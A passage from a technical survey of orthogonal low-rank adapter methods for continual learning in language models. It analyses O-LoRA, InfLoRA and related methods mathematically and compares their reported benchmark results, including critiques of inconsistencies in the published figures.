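| $(1,0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | $(0,1,0)$ |
| $(0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $(0,1,0)$ |
| $(0,0,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $(0,0,0)$ |

With $B_2 = (1,0,0)$, the published O-LoRA condition holds exactly, but the output still changes. With $B_2 = (0,1,0)$, both factors are orthogonal to the corresponding earlier factors, and the output changes by the same amount. Only $B_2 = (0,0,1)$ leaves the output unchanged, because this row is orthogonal to $h$.

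The second case is surprising because the earlier adapter uses only the first coordinate of $h$, but the old task may still depend on the second coordinate through the pretrained matrix $W$, which acts on all of $h$.

The error signal determines whether the movement does harm. If $\delta = (1,0,0)$, then $A_1$ spans it, and the old loss stays the same to first order in all three cases. If $\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, the loss changes by 0.5 in the first two cases and does not change in the third.

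*Latent-LoRA* (2026) makes a similar point in general form. Its measure of interference between two adapters multiplies a term from the input-side factors by a term from the output-side factors, so making one pair of factors orthogonal leaves the other pair unconstrained. It concludes that standard LoRA has no uniform bound over all inputs. *Latent-LoRA* instead fixes both factors in advance, using the main directions of the pretrained matrix, and trains only a small matrix between them.

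### What the released O-LoRA code protects

*Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (Wang, Su and Ma, 2026) follows the official O-LoRA implementation and reports that it differs from the O-LoRA paper in two ways. The code penalizes the input-side factor, and it sums the absolute values of the overlaps instead of their squares. If this code produced the published scores, the second row of the table, where both overlaps are zero, shows the best that O-LoRA's constraint could achieve there.

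They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to label the topics of Wikipedia entries and then to classify Amazon reviews, and they stored the main input directions of the first task. After the second task, the new adapter's response to those directions was 7.72% as large as the whole update. This is a ratio of lengths, so in squared entries it would be about 0.6%. Exact orthogonality between the factors would not necessarily bring the response to zero, as the second row of the table shows.

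To close the gap, Wang, Su and Ma require $B_tV = 0$, where the columns of $V$ are the stored input directions. Because $A_t$ starts at zero, they can remove the stored directions from $B_t$ before training without affecting the model. They then remove the same directions from each gradient of $B_t$ and from each step the optimizer takes.

The last correction is necessary because Adam rescales each weight separately. Suppose the protected direction is $(1,1)$ and the corrected gradient is $(1,-1)$, so their dot product is zero. If Adam doubles the second entry, the step becomes $(1,-2)$ and the dot product is $-1$. With all three corrections, the response to old inputs fell from 7.72% to 0.002%, and both factors of the new adapter stayed trainable.

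A single adapter reused for every task is harder to protect. Its $B$ already responds to old inputs, so any change to $A$ changes the adapter's output on them, even if every update to $B$ is orthogonal to the old input directions. In the same two-task test, correcting only the updates to $B$ left a response of 16.44%, and only freezing $A$ left 15.33%. Doing both left 0.005%. Giving each task a new adapter therefore keeps the old weights intact and also avoids starting with a $B$ trained to respond to old inputs.

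### From one layer to the whole network

So far the argument covers one layer. By induction, if the new adapters output zero on old inputs in every layer, the whole network's output on those inputs does not change.

Number the adapted matrices $1, \dots, L$ in the order in which the model applies them, and follow one old example through the network.

1. The input to the first matrix comes from parts of the model that training does not touch, so it is the same as before. The new adapter adds $A_tB_th_1 = 0$, so the output is also the same.
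2. Suppose the outputs of matrices $1$ to $l-1$ are unchanged. Everything between them and matrix $l$ is a fixed computation, so matrix $l$ receives its old input $h_l$. Its new adapter adds $A_tB_th_l = 0$, so its output is unchanged too.

The final prediction and the loss therefore stay the same. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) states this result as a lemma for any update whose output is zero on the old inputs to every layer. *KUDA* (2026) relies on the same property to remove selected knowledge from a language model while keeping the rest. Because the old inputs reach every layer unchanged, the directions stored after the first task remain correct after later tasks.

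The guarantee no longer carries from layer to layer when orthogonality is only approximate. A small nonzero adapter output in one layer changes the next layer's input, and the adapter there may not output zero on the changed input. These errors can grow with depth, and they also distort the record of old inputs used to constrain later updates. For an unseen example from an old task, the guarantee covers only the part of its input that lies within the stored directions.

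### How many tasks fit

A space of width $d$ holds at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, and therefore at most $d/r$ mutually orthogonal adapters of rank $r$. At rank 8, that is $1{,}024/8 = 128$ adapters in a model of width 1,024, such as T5-large, and $4{,}096/8 = 512$ in a model of width 4,096. The fifteen-task sequences in the O-LoRA paper would use $15 \times 8 = 120$ directions, or about 12% of the smaller space, so a lack of room does not explain any loss of accuracy on them.

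Wang and colleagues say that sequences of hundreds of tasks need further investigation. T5-large can fit at most 128 mutually orthogonal adapters. Training could continue past that number because the orthogonality penalty is soft, but the 129th adapter would have to overlap with earlier ones.

InfLoRA's memory can fill much sooner, because its size depends on the old tasks' inputs, not on the adapter's rank. A thousand training examples of 50 tokens each send 50,000 vectors into a layer. If the layer's input width is 1,024, these vectors will normally span the whole space, and only $B_t = 0$ gives exactly zero on all of them. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* calls it unrealistic to expect an exact null space, the set of directions in which no old input has a component. InfLoRA therefore stores only enough directions to reach its threshold.

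If each task needs 100 new directions to reach the threshold, ten tasks take up 1,000 of the 1,024, leaving 24 for the next task. O-LoRA would have used 80 directions by then, and it has more room mainly because it protects less. Tasks with similar inputs add fewer directions, since the memory already covers most of what they need. But instruction-tuned models handle varied text, and the inputs a layer receives include everything the pretrained model computes about that text.

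### What related tasks lose

Related tasks can run out of useful directions even when most of the space is unused. If the adapter for Yelp reviews learned to respond to a direction that separates praise from complaint, a later adapter for Amazon reviews would probably benefit from the same direction, but orthogonality would rule it out.

Liu and colleagues measure this cost with a fraction they call $\rho_t$. Let $\Delta W_t^*$ be the update that training on task $t$ would produce without any constraint. Let $P_{<t}$ be the projection onto the span of the rows of $B_1, \dots, B_{t-1}$, the directions that earlier adapters read. Then

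$$\rho_t = \frac{\|\Delta W_t^* P_{<t}\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W_t^*\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The constraint $B_iB_t^\top = 0$ forces the new update to have no component in those directions. The closest update it allows is $\Delta W_t^*(I - P_{<t})$, which discards exactly a share $\rho_t$ of the squared entries. If the earlier adapter reads $(1,0,0)$ and the unconstrained new one would read $(3,4,0)$, then $\rho_t = 9/25 = 0.36$. If the new one would read $(4,3,0)$, it is 0.64.

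Some overlap arises by chance. If earlier adapters span $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, an update whose rows point in random directions has an expected $\rho_t$ of $k/d$. With three earlier adapters of rank 10 in width 1,024, that is about 3%. Only overlap above this level indicates that the tasks have something in common.

A high $\rho_t$ also doesn't mean an equal loss of accuracy. Earlier adapters stay active, so the Amazon task already benefits from whatever the Yelp adapter does with its direction. If the tasks were identical, the new update would be tiny, and losing most of it would barely reduce accuracy. The constrained adapter may also get the same information from other directions, since the allowed update closest to $\Delta W_t^*$ is not necessarily the best allowed update for the task. The loss of accuracy should be largest when a new task needs the old direction but has to respond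 to it differently. For example, an adapter for detecting sarcasm in reviews might need to read praise but write a different output.

The definition applies to input-side constraints. For the penalty as printed in the O-LoRA paper, the matching quantity would project the columns of $\Delta W_t^*$ onto the span of earlier output directions. For InfLoRA, $P_{<t}$ would project onto the stored inputs, which usually cover more dimensions and so discard more.

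Exact protection also prevents later training on related tasks from improving the network's output on old inputs. By the induction, this output cannot change, so backward transfer on those inputs is exactly zero. In the first-order formula, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's looser rule would allow any update with $\delta^\top A_tB_th \le 0$, but computing $\delta$ and $h$ requires stored examples.

### A proposed law of subspace angles

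Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that the angle between two tasks predicts how much the model forgets. Each task has a gradient subspace, the span of its loss gradients during training. The smallest principal angle $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's subspace and any direction in the other's. It is 0° if the subspaces share even one direction and 90° if they are fully orthogonal. The proposed law for forgetting is

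$$F = \alpha(1 - \cos^2\theta_{\min}) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate, the size of the update and the curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ is forgetting from other sources. Steele makes four assumptions:

- gradient subspaces stay stable during training;
- interference occurs mainly between consecutive tasks;
- the loss is smooth;
- the effective rank of updates, a measure of how many directions carry most of the gradient, stops growing with the adapter's rank when the angle is large.

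The fourth is an observation from Steele's experiments, where rank-16 adapters had an average effective rank of 1.3.

The sign of this law is odd. Since $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, a positive $\alpha$ means that forgetting is greatest when the tasks are orthogonal. Steele's own proof starts from a bound that goes the other way,

$$F \le \|\nabla L_i\|\,\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_{\min} + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta_t\|^2,$$

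where $\nabla L_i$ is the old task's gradient, $\Delta_t$ is the new update and $L$ limits the curvature. This bound shrinks as the angle grows, in agreement with the first-order derivation above. The next line of the proof replaces it with the law, and that step does not follow. When the tasks are aligned, the bound is at its largest, while the law has only $\beta$ left.

Steele acknowledges the problem and says that the sign came from the data rather than the theory, because more diverse tasks in these experiments were also easier to forget. That could be true of real tasks, but it is harder to accept for the synthetic test, which uses artificial gradient matrices with chosen angles between them. There the angle term had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting, with fitted values of $\alpha = 1.93$ and $\beta = -0.07$, although the theorem requires $\beta \ge 0$. Steele explains how to generate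 the matrices but not how to compute forgetting from them, so the near-perfect fit may reflect the test's setup. Taken literally, the law predicts that moving two tasks from 60° to 90° apart would increase forgetting by about a third.

The real tests used small models. Steele trained ViT-Base, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, with five random seeds. Steele also trained RoBERTa-base, a language model for classification, on five tasks from the GLUE benchmark in sequence, with three seeds. The table shows the results for ordinary LoRA in percent.

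| Rank | CIFAR-100 forgetting | CIFAR-100 final accuracy | GLUE forgetting | GLUE final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8.6 | 90.2 | 8.8 | 63.9 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 11.1 | 66.6 |
| 16 | 12.7 | 86.9 | 10.8 | 70.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the simple correlation between angle and forgetting was $-0.507$, so tasks further apart interfered less, as the first-order argument predicts and contrary to the law. Steele attributes this to confounding, arguing that similar tasks also transfer more easily and so suffer less forgetting, but that would push the correlation upward. A separate analysis by layer gave a positive correlation of 0.525, with six of seven layers agreeing. Neither number deserves much weight because, as Steele notes, a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs of tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly $-0.2$ to 0.9.

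Steele also compared O-LoRA with ordinary LoRA on CIFAR-100 at rank 8. Forgetting was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% without, a difference well within the noise ($p = 0.73$). Steele concludes that orthogonal methods add little when tasks are already nearly orthogonal. But the average angle was about 60° with both methods, so O-LoRA's penalty hardly changed it, and the comparison can't show what a larger angle would have done. An angle of 60° also isn't especially close to orthogonal, since two random eight-dimensional subspaces in a model of width 768 would typically be about 80° apart. Steele has no result for InfLoRA because it ran out of memory.

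The part of the paper on rank is more plausible, though the evidence is thin. Steele proposes that the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \min\left(r, \frac{c}{1 - \cos\theta}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. With $c = 1$, the limit is 2 at an angle of 60°, so raising the rank from 4 to 16 would make no difference. At 10° the limit is about 66, and every increase in rank within the usual range would count. Rank should therefore affect forgetting when tasks are similar and stop mattering when they are far apart.

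In the synthetic test, forgetting varied by only 0.8% of its mean across ranks 1 to 32. It varied by 18.5% on CIFAR-100 and 9.9% on GLUE, and Steele calls these results approximately independent of rank. But rank 8 produced 57% more forgetting than rank 4 on CIFAR-100 and 26% more on GLUE, so the data don't fully support the advice not to lower the rank to reduce forgetting. A better reason to keep the rank up is that higher ranks had better final accuracy on GLUE despite forgetting more (last column of the table).

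Steele reports that the correlation between rank and forgetting is 0.68 when the angle between tasks is small and 0.12 when it is large, with the change at around 38°. But the CIFAR-100 pairs were all at 45° or more and the GLUE pairs at 51° or more, so neither benchmark tested the small angles at which rank is supposed to matter. Steele uses the small-angle correlation to explain why Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that higher rank led to more forgetting in instruction tuning. This explanation assumes that instruction tasks lie at small angles to one another, which Steele did not measure.

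## Accuracy and forgetting on task-sequence benchmarks

A task-sequence benchmark fixes a list of tasks and one or more orders for training on them. The model trains on one task at a time and is tested on all of them at the end. Most of the evidence on orthogonal adapters for language models comes from three such benchmarks: the "standard" benchmark of text classification, a longer one of fifteen tasks, and TRACE, which includes summarizing, coding and arithmetic. O-LoRA has been tested on all three. InfLoRA's original results are on images.

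### What the benchmarks contain

The standard benchmark comes from five text-classification datasets that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun published in 2015. Wang and colleagues used four of them in the O-LoRA paper, where the model classifies Wikipedia entries, Yahoo questions and news stories by topic, and Amazon reviews by sentiment.

The 15-task benchmark adds Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and nine tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. Four of the fifteen tasks involve classifying sentiment, three classifying topics, and three identifying the logical relationship between two sentences. The other five vary more, and include deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Each task has at most 1,000 training examples, so with one epoch and a batch size of 64, an adapter gets at most about 16 updates before the next task begins.

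Wang and colleagues argue in the TRACE paper that both benchmarks have become too easy and too familiar. Their datasets are part of the Flan collection, which developers widely use for instruction tuning, so a newer model may have been trained on the tasks before the sequence starts. TRACE instead uses eight datasets that most models had probably not been trained on, each with 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

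| Dataset | What the model has to do | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-STANCE | Judge the stance of a Chinese social-media post | Accuracy |
| FOMC | Judge whether a central-bank text is hawkish or dovish | Accuracy |
| MeetingBank | Summarize a city council meeting | ROUGE-L (overlap with a reference summary) |
| Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program | Edit similarity |
| ScienceQA | Answer school science questions | Accuracy |
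| NumGLUE-cm and NumGLUE-ds | Solve short arithmetic problems (two datasets) | Accuracy |
| 20Minuten | Simplify a German news article | SARI (a text-simplification score) |

The overall TRACE score is the average of these eight numbers, so a score of 44 doesn't mean that 44% of the answers were right. Some of the eight also differ little between methods. On 20Minuten, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 39.5 with six worked examples in the prompt and no training, and 40.8 after full fine-tuning on the whole sequence. That dataset adds about five points to nearly every method's average.

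Almost all of the printed NumGLUE-cm scores are multiples of 1/81, such as 0.383 (31/81) and 0.247 (20/81), which suggests a test set of 81 problems instead of 2,000. With 81 problems, a score near 35% has a standard error of about five points. *SAE-FD* (2026), which also uses TRACE, lists 500 test examples per task, so TRACE scores in different papers may come from different test items.

### Task orders

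Task order determines which task comes last, and a model tends to keep answering in the style of its latest training. In the TRACE paper, all five models scored 3% or less on FOMC, a task on central-bank texts, right after full fine-tuning on ScienceQA. Llama-2-7B-Chat had scored 65.8% on FOMC one task earlier, and it recovered to 59.5% after training on arithmetic problems, without seeing any more central-bank texts.

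Training on arithmetic can't have retaught the model to read central-bank statements, so the model had probably kept most of that skill and was answering in the wrong format. *SAE-FD* explains that the classification tasks in TRACE count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Backward transfer on TRACE therefore reflects both lost skill and failure to use the expected answer format.

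TRACE's default order has eight tasks and ends with 20Minuten. Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on Llama-2-7B-Chat, reusing it for each task in this order. Training on 20Minuten cut its average on the first seven tasks from 34.0 to 9.2, and its scores on ScienceQA and both arithmetic datasets fell to zero. This step caused most of the drop to the final score of 12.7, so the adapter might have scored much higher with a different last task.

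Researchers therefore usually report results for several task orders. O-LoRA uses three orders for the standard benchmark (numbered 1 to 3) and three for the 15-task benchmark (4 to 6). *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses two for TRACE, the default and one with 20Minuten fourth and ScienceQA last. But it uses versions of the datasets with written-out reasoning, so its scores would not be comparable with ordinary TRACE scores even in the default order.

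### O-LoRA on T5 in 2023

The original O-LoRA results are for T5-large. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task, averaged over the three task orders of each benchmark.

| Method | Standard benchmark | 15 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adapter reused for every task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| LFPT5 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
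| Progressive Prompts | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| Separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Freezing each adapter and training a new one for the next task accounts for most of the improvement over reusing one adapter. This added 22.7 points on the standard benchmark and 59.6 on the 15-task benchmark. O-LoRA's orthogonality penalty added another 9.4 and 8.4 points, respectively.

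LFPT5 was the strongest earlier method that doesn't need to know which task an example belongs to. It trains a soft prompt (learned vectors placed before the input) that both solves the tasks and generates imitation examples of old ones for replay. Wang and colleagues claim that O-LoRA improves on LFPT5 by "over 24%" on the standard benchmark, but their table gives scores of 75.8 for O-LoRA and 72.7 for LFPT5, a gain of 3.1 points, or about 4%. They may have named the wrong method, since O-LoRA's score is 24.9% higher than the 60.7 scored by another baseline, L2P.

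The O-LoRA paper says its method outperforms previous methods on every order of the standard benchmark, but on order 3 LFPT5 scored 77.9 and O-LoRA 76.3. On 15 tasks, O-LoRA leads LFPT5 by 0.4 points on average but trails it by 3.4 points on one of the three orders. O-LoRA's scores there range from 64.8 to 72.3 depending on the order, and the paper gives no standard deviations, so the 15-task result looks like a tie.

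Progressive Prompts is well ahead on 15 tasks, scoring between 77.7 and 78.0 in every task order. It learns a separate prompt for each task and needs the task's identity at test time to select the right one, whereas O-LoRA has the harder problem of working without it.

O-LoRA scored 5.8 points higher than separately trained models on the standard benchmark, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it uses knowledge from earlier tasks to learn new ones. But separately trained models should score close to the best achievable result, and theirs scored 70.0, ten points below joint training. Liu and colleagues trained a separate T5-large adapter for each task and scored 81.4 on the same benchmark when an oracle picked the adapter. On 15 tasks, their separate adapters scored 77.5, close to the 78.1 that Wang and colleagues reported in 2023. The 70.0 was therefore probably a weak baseline, and O-LoRA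 more likely scored about six points below separate training.

Wang and colleagues repeated the standard benchmark with other models:

| Model | O-LoRA | Joint training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-base | 74.7 | 78.5 |
| T5-large | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.1 | 77.1 |

They note that T5-XL beat the larger LLaMA-7B and suggest that encoder-decoder models like T5 may resist forgetting better. Final accuracy alone can't show this, because it also depends on how well each model learned the tasks. The gap to joint training is a better guide, and it is slightly smaller for LLaMA-7B (1.0 points) than for T5-XL (1.3).

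### Reruns on newer models

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published new runs of O-LoRA on Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B as baselines for their method, CoDe-LoRA. They also ran N-LoRA (2025), which tries to keep adapters from changing the same individual weights, and CLoRA (2025), which regularizes a single adapter shared by all tasks. Each adapter had rank 8 and trained for one epoch per task, and the scores are averages of three runs.

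The last column of the table gives each method's average score across tasks, each measured right after training on it. It is calculated from the two TRACE columns before it as $S - \tfrac{7}{8}F$, where $S$ is the final score and $F$ is the backward transfer. The factor is $\tfrac{7}{8}$ because later training could change the scores on only seven of the eight tasks.

| Model and method | Standard | 15 tasks | TRACE score | TRACE backward transfer | TRACE score right after training |
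| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, O-LoRA | 77.0 | 67.8 | 44.2 | -3.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, N-LoRA | 73.9 | 57.4 | 44.0 | -1.6 | 45.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, CLoRA | 78.0 | 67.8 | 45.3 | -6.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, O-LoRA | 70.7 | 64.0 | 41.3 | -5.2 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, N-LoRA | 65.9 | 58.9 | 41.8 | -4.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, CLoRA | 68.0 | 61.6 | 39.8 | -10.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, O-LoRA | 80.4 | 83.3 | 60.2 | -1.3 | 61.3 |
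| Qwen3.5-4B, N-LoRA | 79.0 | 81.6 | 58.4 | -1.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CLoRA | 80.7 | 82.1 | 60.8 | -4.0 | 64.3 |

On the two classification benchmarks, O-LoRA is first or close to first on all three models, even though it is the oldest of the three methods. On TRACE, CLoRA forgets the most on all three models but still has the best score on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3.5-4B. It learns each task about three points better than O-LoRA (last column), which on those two models is enough to make up for what it later forgets.

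Separate adapters, with the right one chosen for each input, scored 50.0 on TRACE with Llama-2-7B and 64.2 with Qwen3.5-4B, with no measurable forgetting. O-LoRA scored 5.8 and 4.0 points lower. On Llama-2-7B, forgetting accounts for 3.2 points of the gap and weaker learning of new tasks for 2.6. On Qwen3.5-4B, the newest model, forgetting accounts for only 1.1 points and weaker learning for 2.9, so O-LoRA has mostly solved the problem it was designed for. The weaker learning could come from the orthogonality penalty or from training each adapter on top of the output of all the earlier ones.

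The choice of model also affects accuracy more than the choice among these methods. Switching O-LoRA from Llama-2-7B to Qwen3.5-4B raised its 15-task accuracy by 15.5 points, while the three methods are within 1.7 points of each other on Qwen3.5-4B. Some of that gain may come from Qwen3.5-4B having already trained on these public datasets, a risk the TRACE paper warned about.

### Does N-LoRA beat O-LoRA?

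In the main comparison table of the CoDe-LoRA paper, N-LoRA scores higher than O-LoRA on T5-large, with 78.8 versus 75.8 on the standard benchmark and 72.4 versus 69.6 on 15 tasks. CLoRA scores 79.0 and 68.1. On Llama-2-7B, N-LoRA scores lower than O-LoRA, by 3.1 points on the standard benchmark and 10.4 on 15 tasks. It also scores lower than O-LoRA on both Qwen models.

One explanation is that N-LoRA suits T5 better. Another is that the T5 numbers didn't come from the same experiment. O-LoRA's T5 scores in that table match the 2023 paper to the decimal for all six orders, and so do those of most older baselines. The row for one reused adapter has a copying error. Its 2023 scores for orders 4, 5 and 6 were 2.3, 0.6 and 1.9, with an average of 1.6. The 2026 row has 0.6, 1.9 and 1.6, so the old average is in the order 6 column, and the new average of 1.4 was calculated from the shifted numbers.

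Liu and colleagues ran O-LoRA and N-LoRA on T5-large themselves in a separate test of whether a higher rank helps. O-LoRA scored 76.5 on the standard benchmark and 70.2 on 15 tasks at rank 8, and 76.4 and 70.4 at rank 10, closely replicating the 2023 numbers. They then compare CoDe-LoRA with the strongest rank-10 baseline, whose scores they give as 76.4 and 70.4. Those are O-LoRA's scores, so N-LoRA can't have scored higher at rank 10, although the main table lists it at 78.8 and 72.4.

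Either the two extra ranks lowered N-LoRA's score by more than two points, or its lead disappears when both methods run in the same setup. The second explanation seems more likely, since the extra ranks changed O-LoRA's scores by at most 0.2. If so, N-LoRA's lead on T5 comes mostly from differences between two research groups' training setups, and the Llama and Qwen results are a better guide to how the methods compare.

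### InfLoRA on images

Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on three image datasets. ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of 200 kinds of object, is the most informative because they split the same classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The table gives final accuracy in percent. C-LoRA, a 2023 method distinct from the 2025 CLoRA, penalizes changes to weights that earlier adapters used. CODA-P learns prompts instead of adapters.

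| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential training, no protection | 58.7 | 46.1 | 34.6 |
| CODA-P | 73.1 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| C-LoRA | 75.9 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| InfLoRA | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Joint training | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

InfLoRA leads by 1.7 to 3.8 points, with standard deviations under half a point over five runs. Although it sets its constraint in advance, its gap to joint training grows from 3.6 points when the images are split into 5 tasks to 10.1 when the same images are split into 20.

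InfLoRA's lead is smaller on the other two datasets. It scored 74.5 on DomainNet, against 73.2 for CODA-P. On CIFAR100 the two methods effectively tied, with 86.5 for InfLoRA and 86.6 for CODA-P, though an InfLoRA variant with adapters only in the first five layers reached 87.1. Accuracy also depends on how the starting model was pretrained. With 10 tasks on ImageNet-R, InfLoRA scored 75.7 from a model pretrained on labelled images, but 68.3 and 71.8 from two models pretrained without labels. It still beat the other methods with both of those models.

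Liang and Li also report averaged accuracy, the mean of the accuracies measured after each task in the sequence. For InfLoRA with 20 tasks, averaged accuracy is 77.3 and final accuracy is 71.0. What language-model papers call average accuracy corresponds to final accuracy here.

These experiments did not include O-LoRA as a baseline, so they do not compare it with InfLoRA. In *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, Liang and Li (2025) then used T5-large and two text benchmarks. These were the 15-task classification sequence and SuperNI, which has three tasks each in dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis.

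InfLoRA's inventors later proposed GainLoRA, which multiplies each adapter's output by a learned weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. They report that adding it to existing methods for training the adapters improves results. They argue that methods with orthogonality constraints still lose performance because every adapter always contributes at full strength. If a constraint like InfLoRA's held exactly on text, a new adapter would add nothing to old inputs, and reducing its weight on those inputs would make no difference. Their argument is therefore a sign that the inputs InfLoRA's memory leaves out matter in language models.

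### Full fine-tuning as a rival

Wang and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE's eight tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting. The final score was 48.7, with a backward transfer of -8.3. In the 2026 reruns, O-LoRA scored 44.2 on Llama-2-7B, with a backward transfer of -3.6.

Full fine-tuning forgot more than twice as much as O-LoRA but still finished 4.5 points higher because it learned the tasks much better, averaging 55.9 right after each task compared with 47.4 for O-LoRA. The two runs also differed in setup. Full fine-tuning started from the chat version of the model and trained for up to five epochs per task, while O-LoRA trained for one. Full fine-tuning also considerably damaged the model's general abilities, which the TRACE score doesn't measure.

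The TRACE paper reports its own O-LoRA result, using only 500 training examples per task. O-LoRA scored 41.3 and lost 6.2 points on earlier tasks. Progressive Prompts scored 46.2 and lost 2.3, while full fine-tuning scored 23.0 and lost 19. Putting six examples in the prompt, with no training, scored 39.5. The table prints the losses for all methods without minus signs.

That makes O-LoRA look much better than full fine-tuning on small datasets, but the baseline seems to be undertrained. In another experiment in the same paper, full fine-tuning on 500 examples per task scored 23.7 after one epoch per task, 22.0 after three and 39.1 after five. O-LoRA's lead shrinks from 18 points to about 2 against the five-epoch run. O-LoRA might also have gained from more epochs, so either method could win a fair comparison.

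### How far the scores can be compared

The O-LoRA paper and the 2026 reruns train for one epoch per task, while the TRACE paper trained its adapters for three to seven epochs depending on the dataset. Longer training moves the weights further and can make each task disturb earlier ones more. A ranking of methods after one epoch may therefore not hold for someone who trains each adapter until it stops improving.

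The learning rate can change a score by more than the difference between methods. Liu and colleagues report that on Qwen3-0.6B, a single shared adapter with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ scored 10.5 after the 15-task sequence, with a backward transfer of -62. Separate adapters fell from 71.2 to 59.5 at the lower rate of $10^{-4}$, because two of the tasks, CB and COPA, are so small that they get only four to six updates. They therefore used $10^{-4}$ for shared-adapter methods and $10^{-3}$ for their own separate adapters. O-LoRA trains a separate adapter for each task but always adds them together, and they don't say which rate they used for it. If it ran at $10^{-4}$, its 64.0 on 15 tasks could be too low for the same reason.

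Small tasks like these also make the 15-task average less reliable, since each counts for one fifteenth of it. In one of Liu and colleagues' side experiments, a new way of initializing adapters raised the average by 2.3 points, nearly all of it from a 34.1-point gain on CB.

Papers also differ in how they decide what the model answered. If the model writes its answer freely, a model that has drifted can score close to zero, as the reused adapter did on T5. If the evaluator only compares the model's probabilities for the allowed labels, even a badly damaged model will usually score about as well as guessing. Liu and colleagues describe both ways of scoring classification tasks, including a correction for labels that the model favours regardless of the input. It isn't clear which one applies to the baselines.

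The 2023 scores on 15 tasks also depend on the varying penalty weights, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. The natural way to choose a weight is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy across all tasks so far, but that requires test examples from old tasks, which are unavailable if the old data has been deleted. It would also require a new search whenever the task order changes. O-LoRA's main competitors in that comparison may not have been tuned as much. Reassuringly, the 2026 rerun on T5-large came within a point of the original scores, though Liu and colleagues don't list the penalty weights they used.

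Papers sometimes use the same name for different task orders. "Order 3" has four tasks in the O-LoRA paper and fifteen in the GainLoRA paper. Liu and colleagues say they used three orders for every benchmark but list only one for TRACE.

For anyone who plans to customize a model many times, the biggest limitation is that the task sequences are short. The language benchmarks have at most fifteen tasks, and InfLoRA's longest image sequence has twenty.

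O-LoRA takes little compute to train. Liu and colleagues trained T5-large with it on all fifteen tasks in 13.3 minutes on one GPU, and testing took 9.4 minutes. At that rate, training on a hundred tasks of the same size would take about an hour and a half, plus some extra time because the penalty covers a growing list of old adapters. It would be harder to find a hundred tasks that are different enough to be worth learning separately.

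## Experiments that remove or loosen the orthogonality constraint

Most of O-LoRA's lead over a single reused adapter on T5-large comes from freezing each finished adapter. Researchers test what the orthogonality penalty adds by setting its weight to zero and keeping the rest of the method unchanged.

### Switching the penalty off

The table gives average accuracy after the last task. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the last three from *SLoRA* by Yang, Liao and colleagues (2026). Yang's baseline is called sequential LoRA, but it is defined as the sum of separate updates for each task, so it amounts to O-LoRA without the penalty.

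| Model | Tasks | No penalty | O-LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large | Standard benchmark | 66.4 | 75.8 |
| T5-large | 15 tasks | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, first tuned on Alpaca instructions | Standard benchmark, order 1 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Standard benchmark | 62.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | TRACE | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TRACE | 51.5 | 46.5 |

On the classification benchmarks, the penalty adds 8 to 13 points in three of the four comparisons. The fourth, a 44-point gain on LLaMA-7B, is harder to trust because freezing the old adapters without the penalty scored lower than reusing one adapter, which scored 46.7. On T5, freezing the old adapters improved the score.

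On TRACE, the penalty lowers the score. To find out why, Yang and colleagues followed Llama3-8B through the first four TRACE tasks. On the first task, O-LoRA and the baseline scored the same, since there was nothing yet to be orthogonal to. On the next three, O-LoRA learned less well, scoring 10.9, 14.8 and 3.3 points lower than the baseline right after training. It also forgot slightly more, losing 11.1 points on average afterwards compared with the baseline's 9.3.

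The penalty may have been too strong. These adapters had rank 64, so the penalty pushed each new column away from 64 columns of every earlier adapter, instead of 8 as in the original experiments. If Yang and colleagues kept a weight that suits rank 8, the penalty was several times stronger than in those experiments. That would explain the poor learning, but not the extra forgetting.

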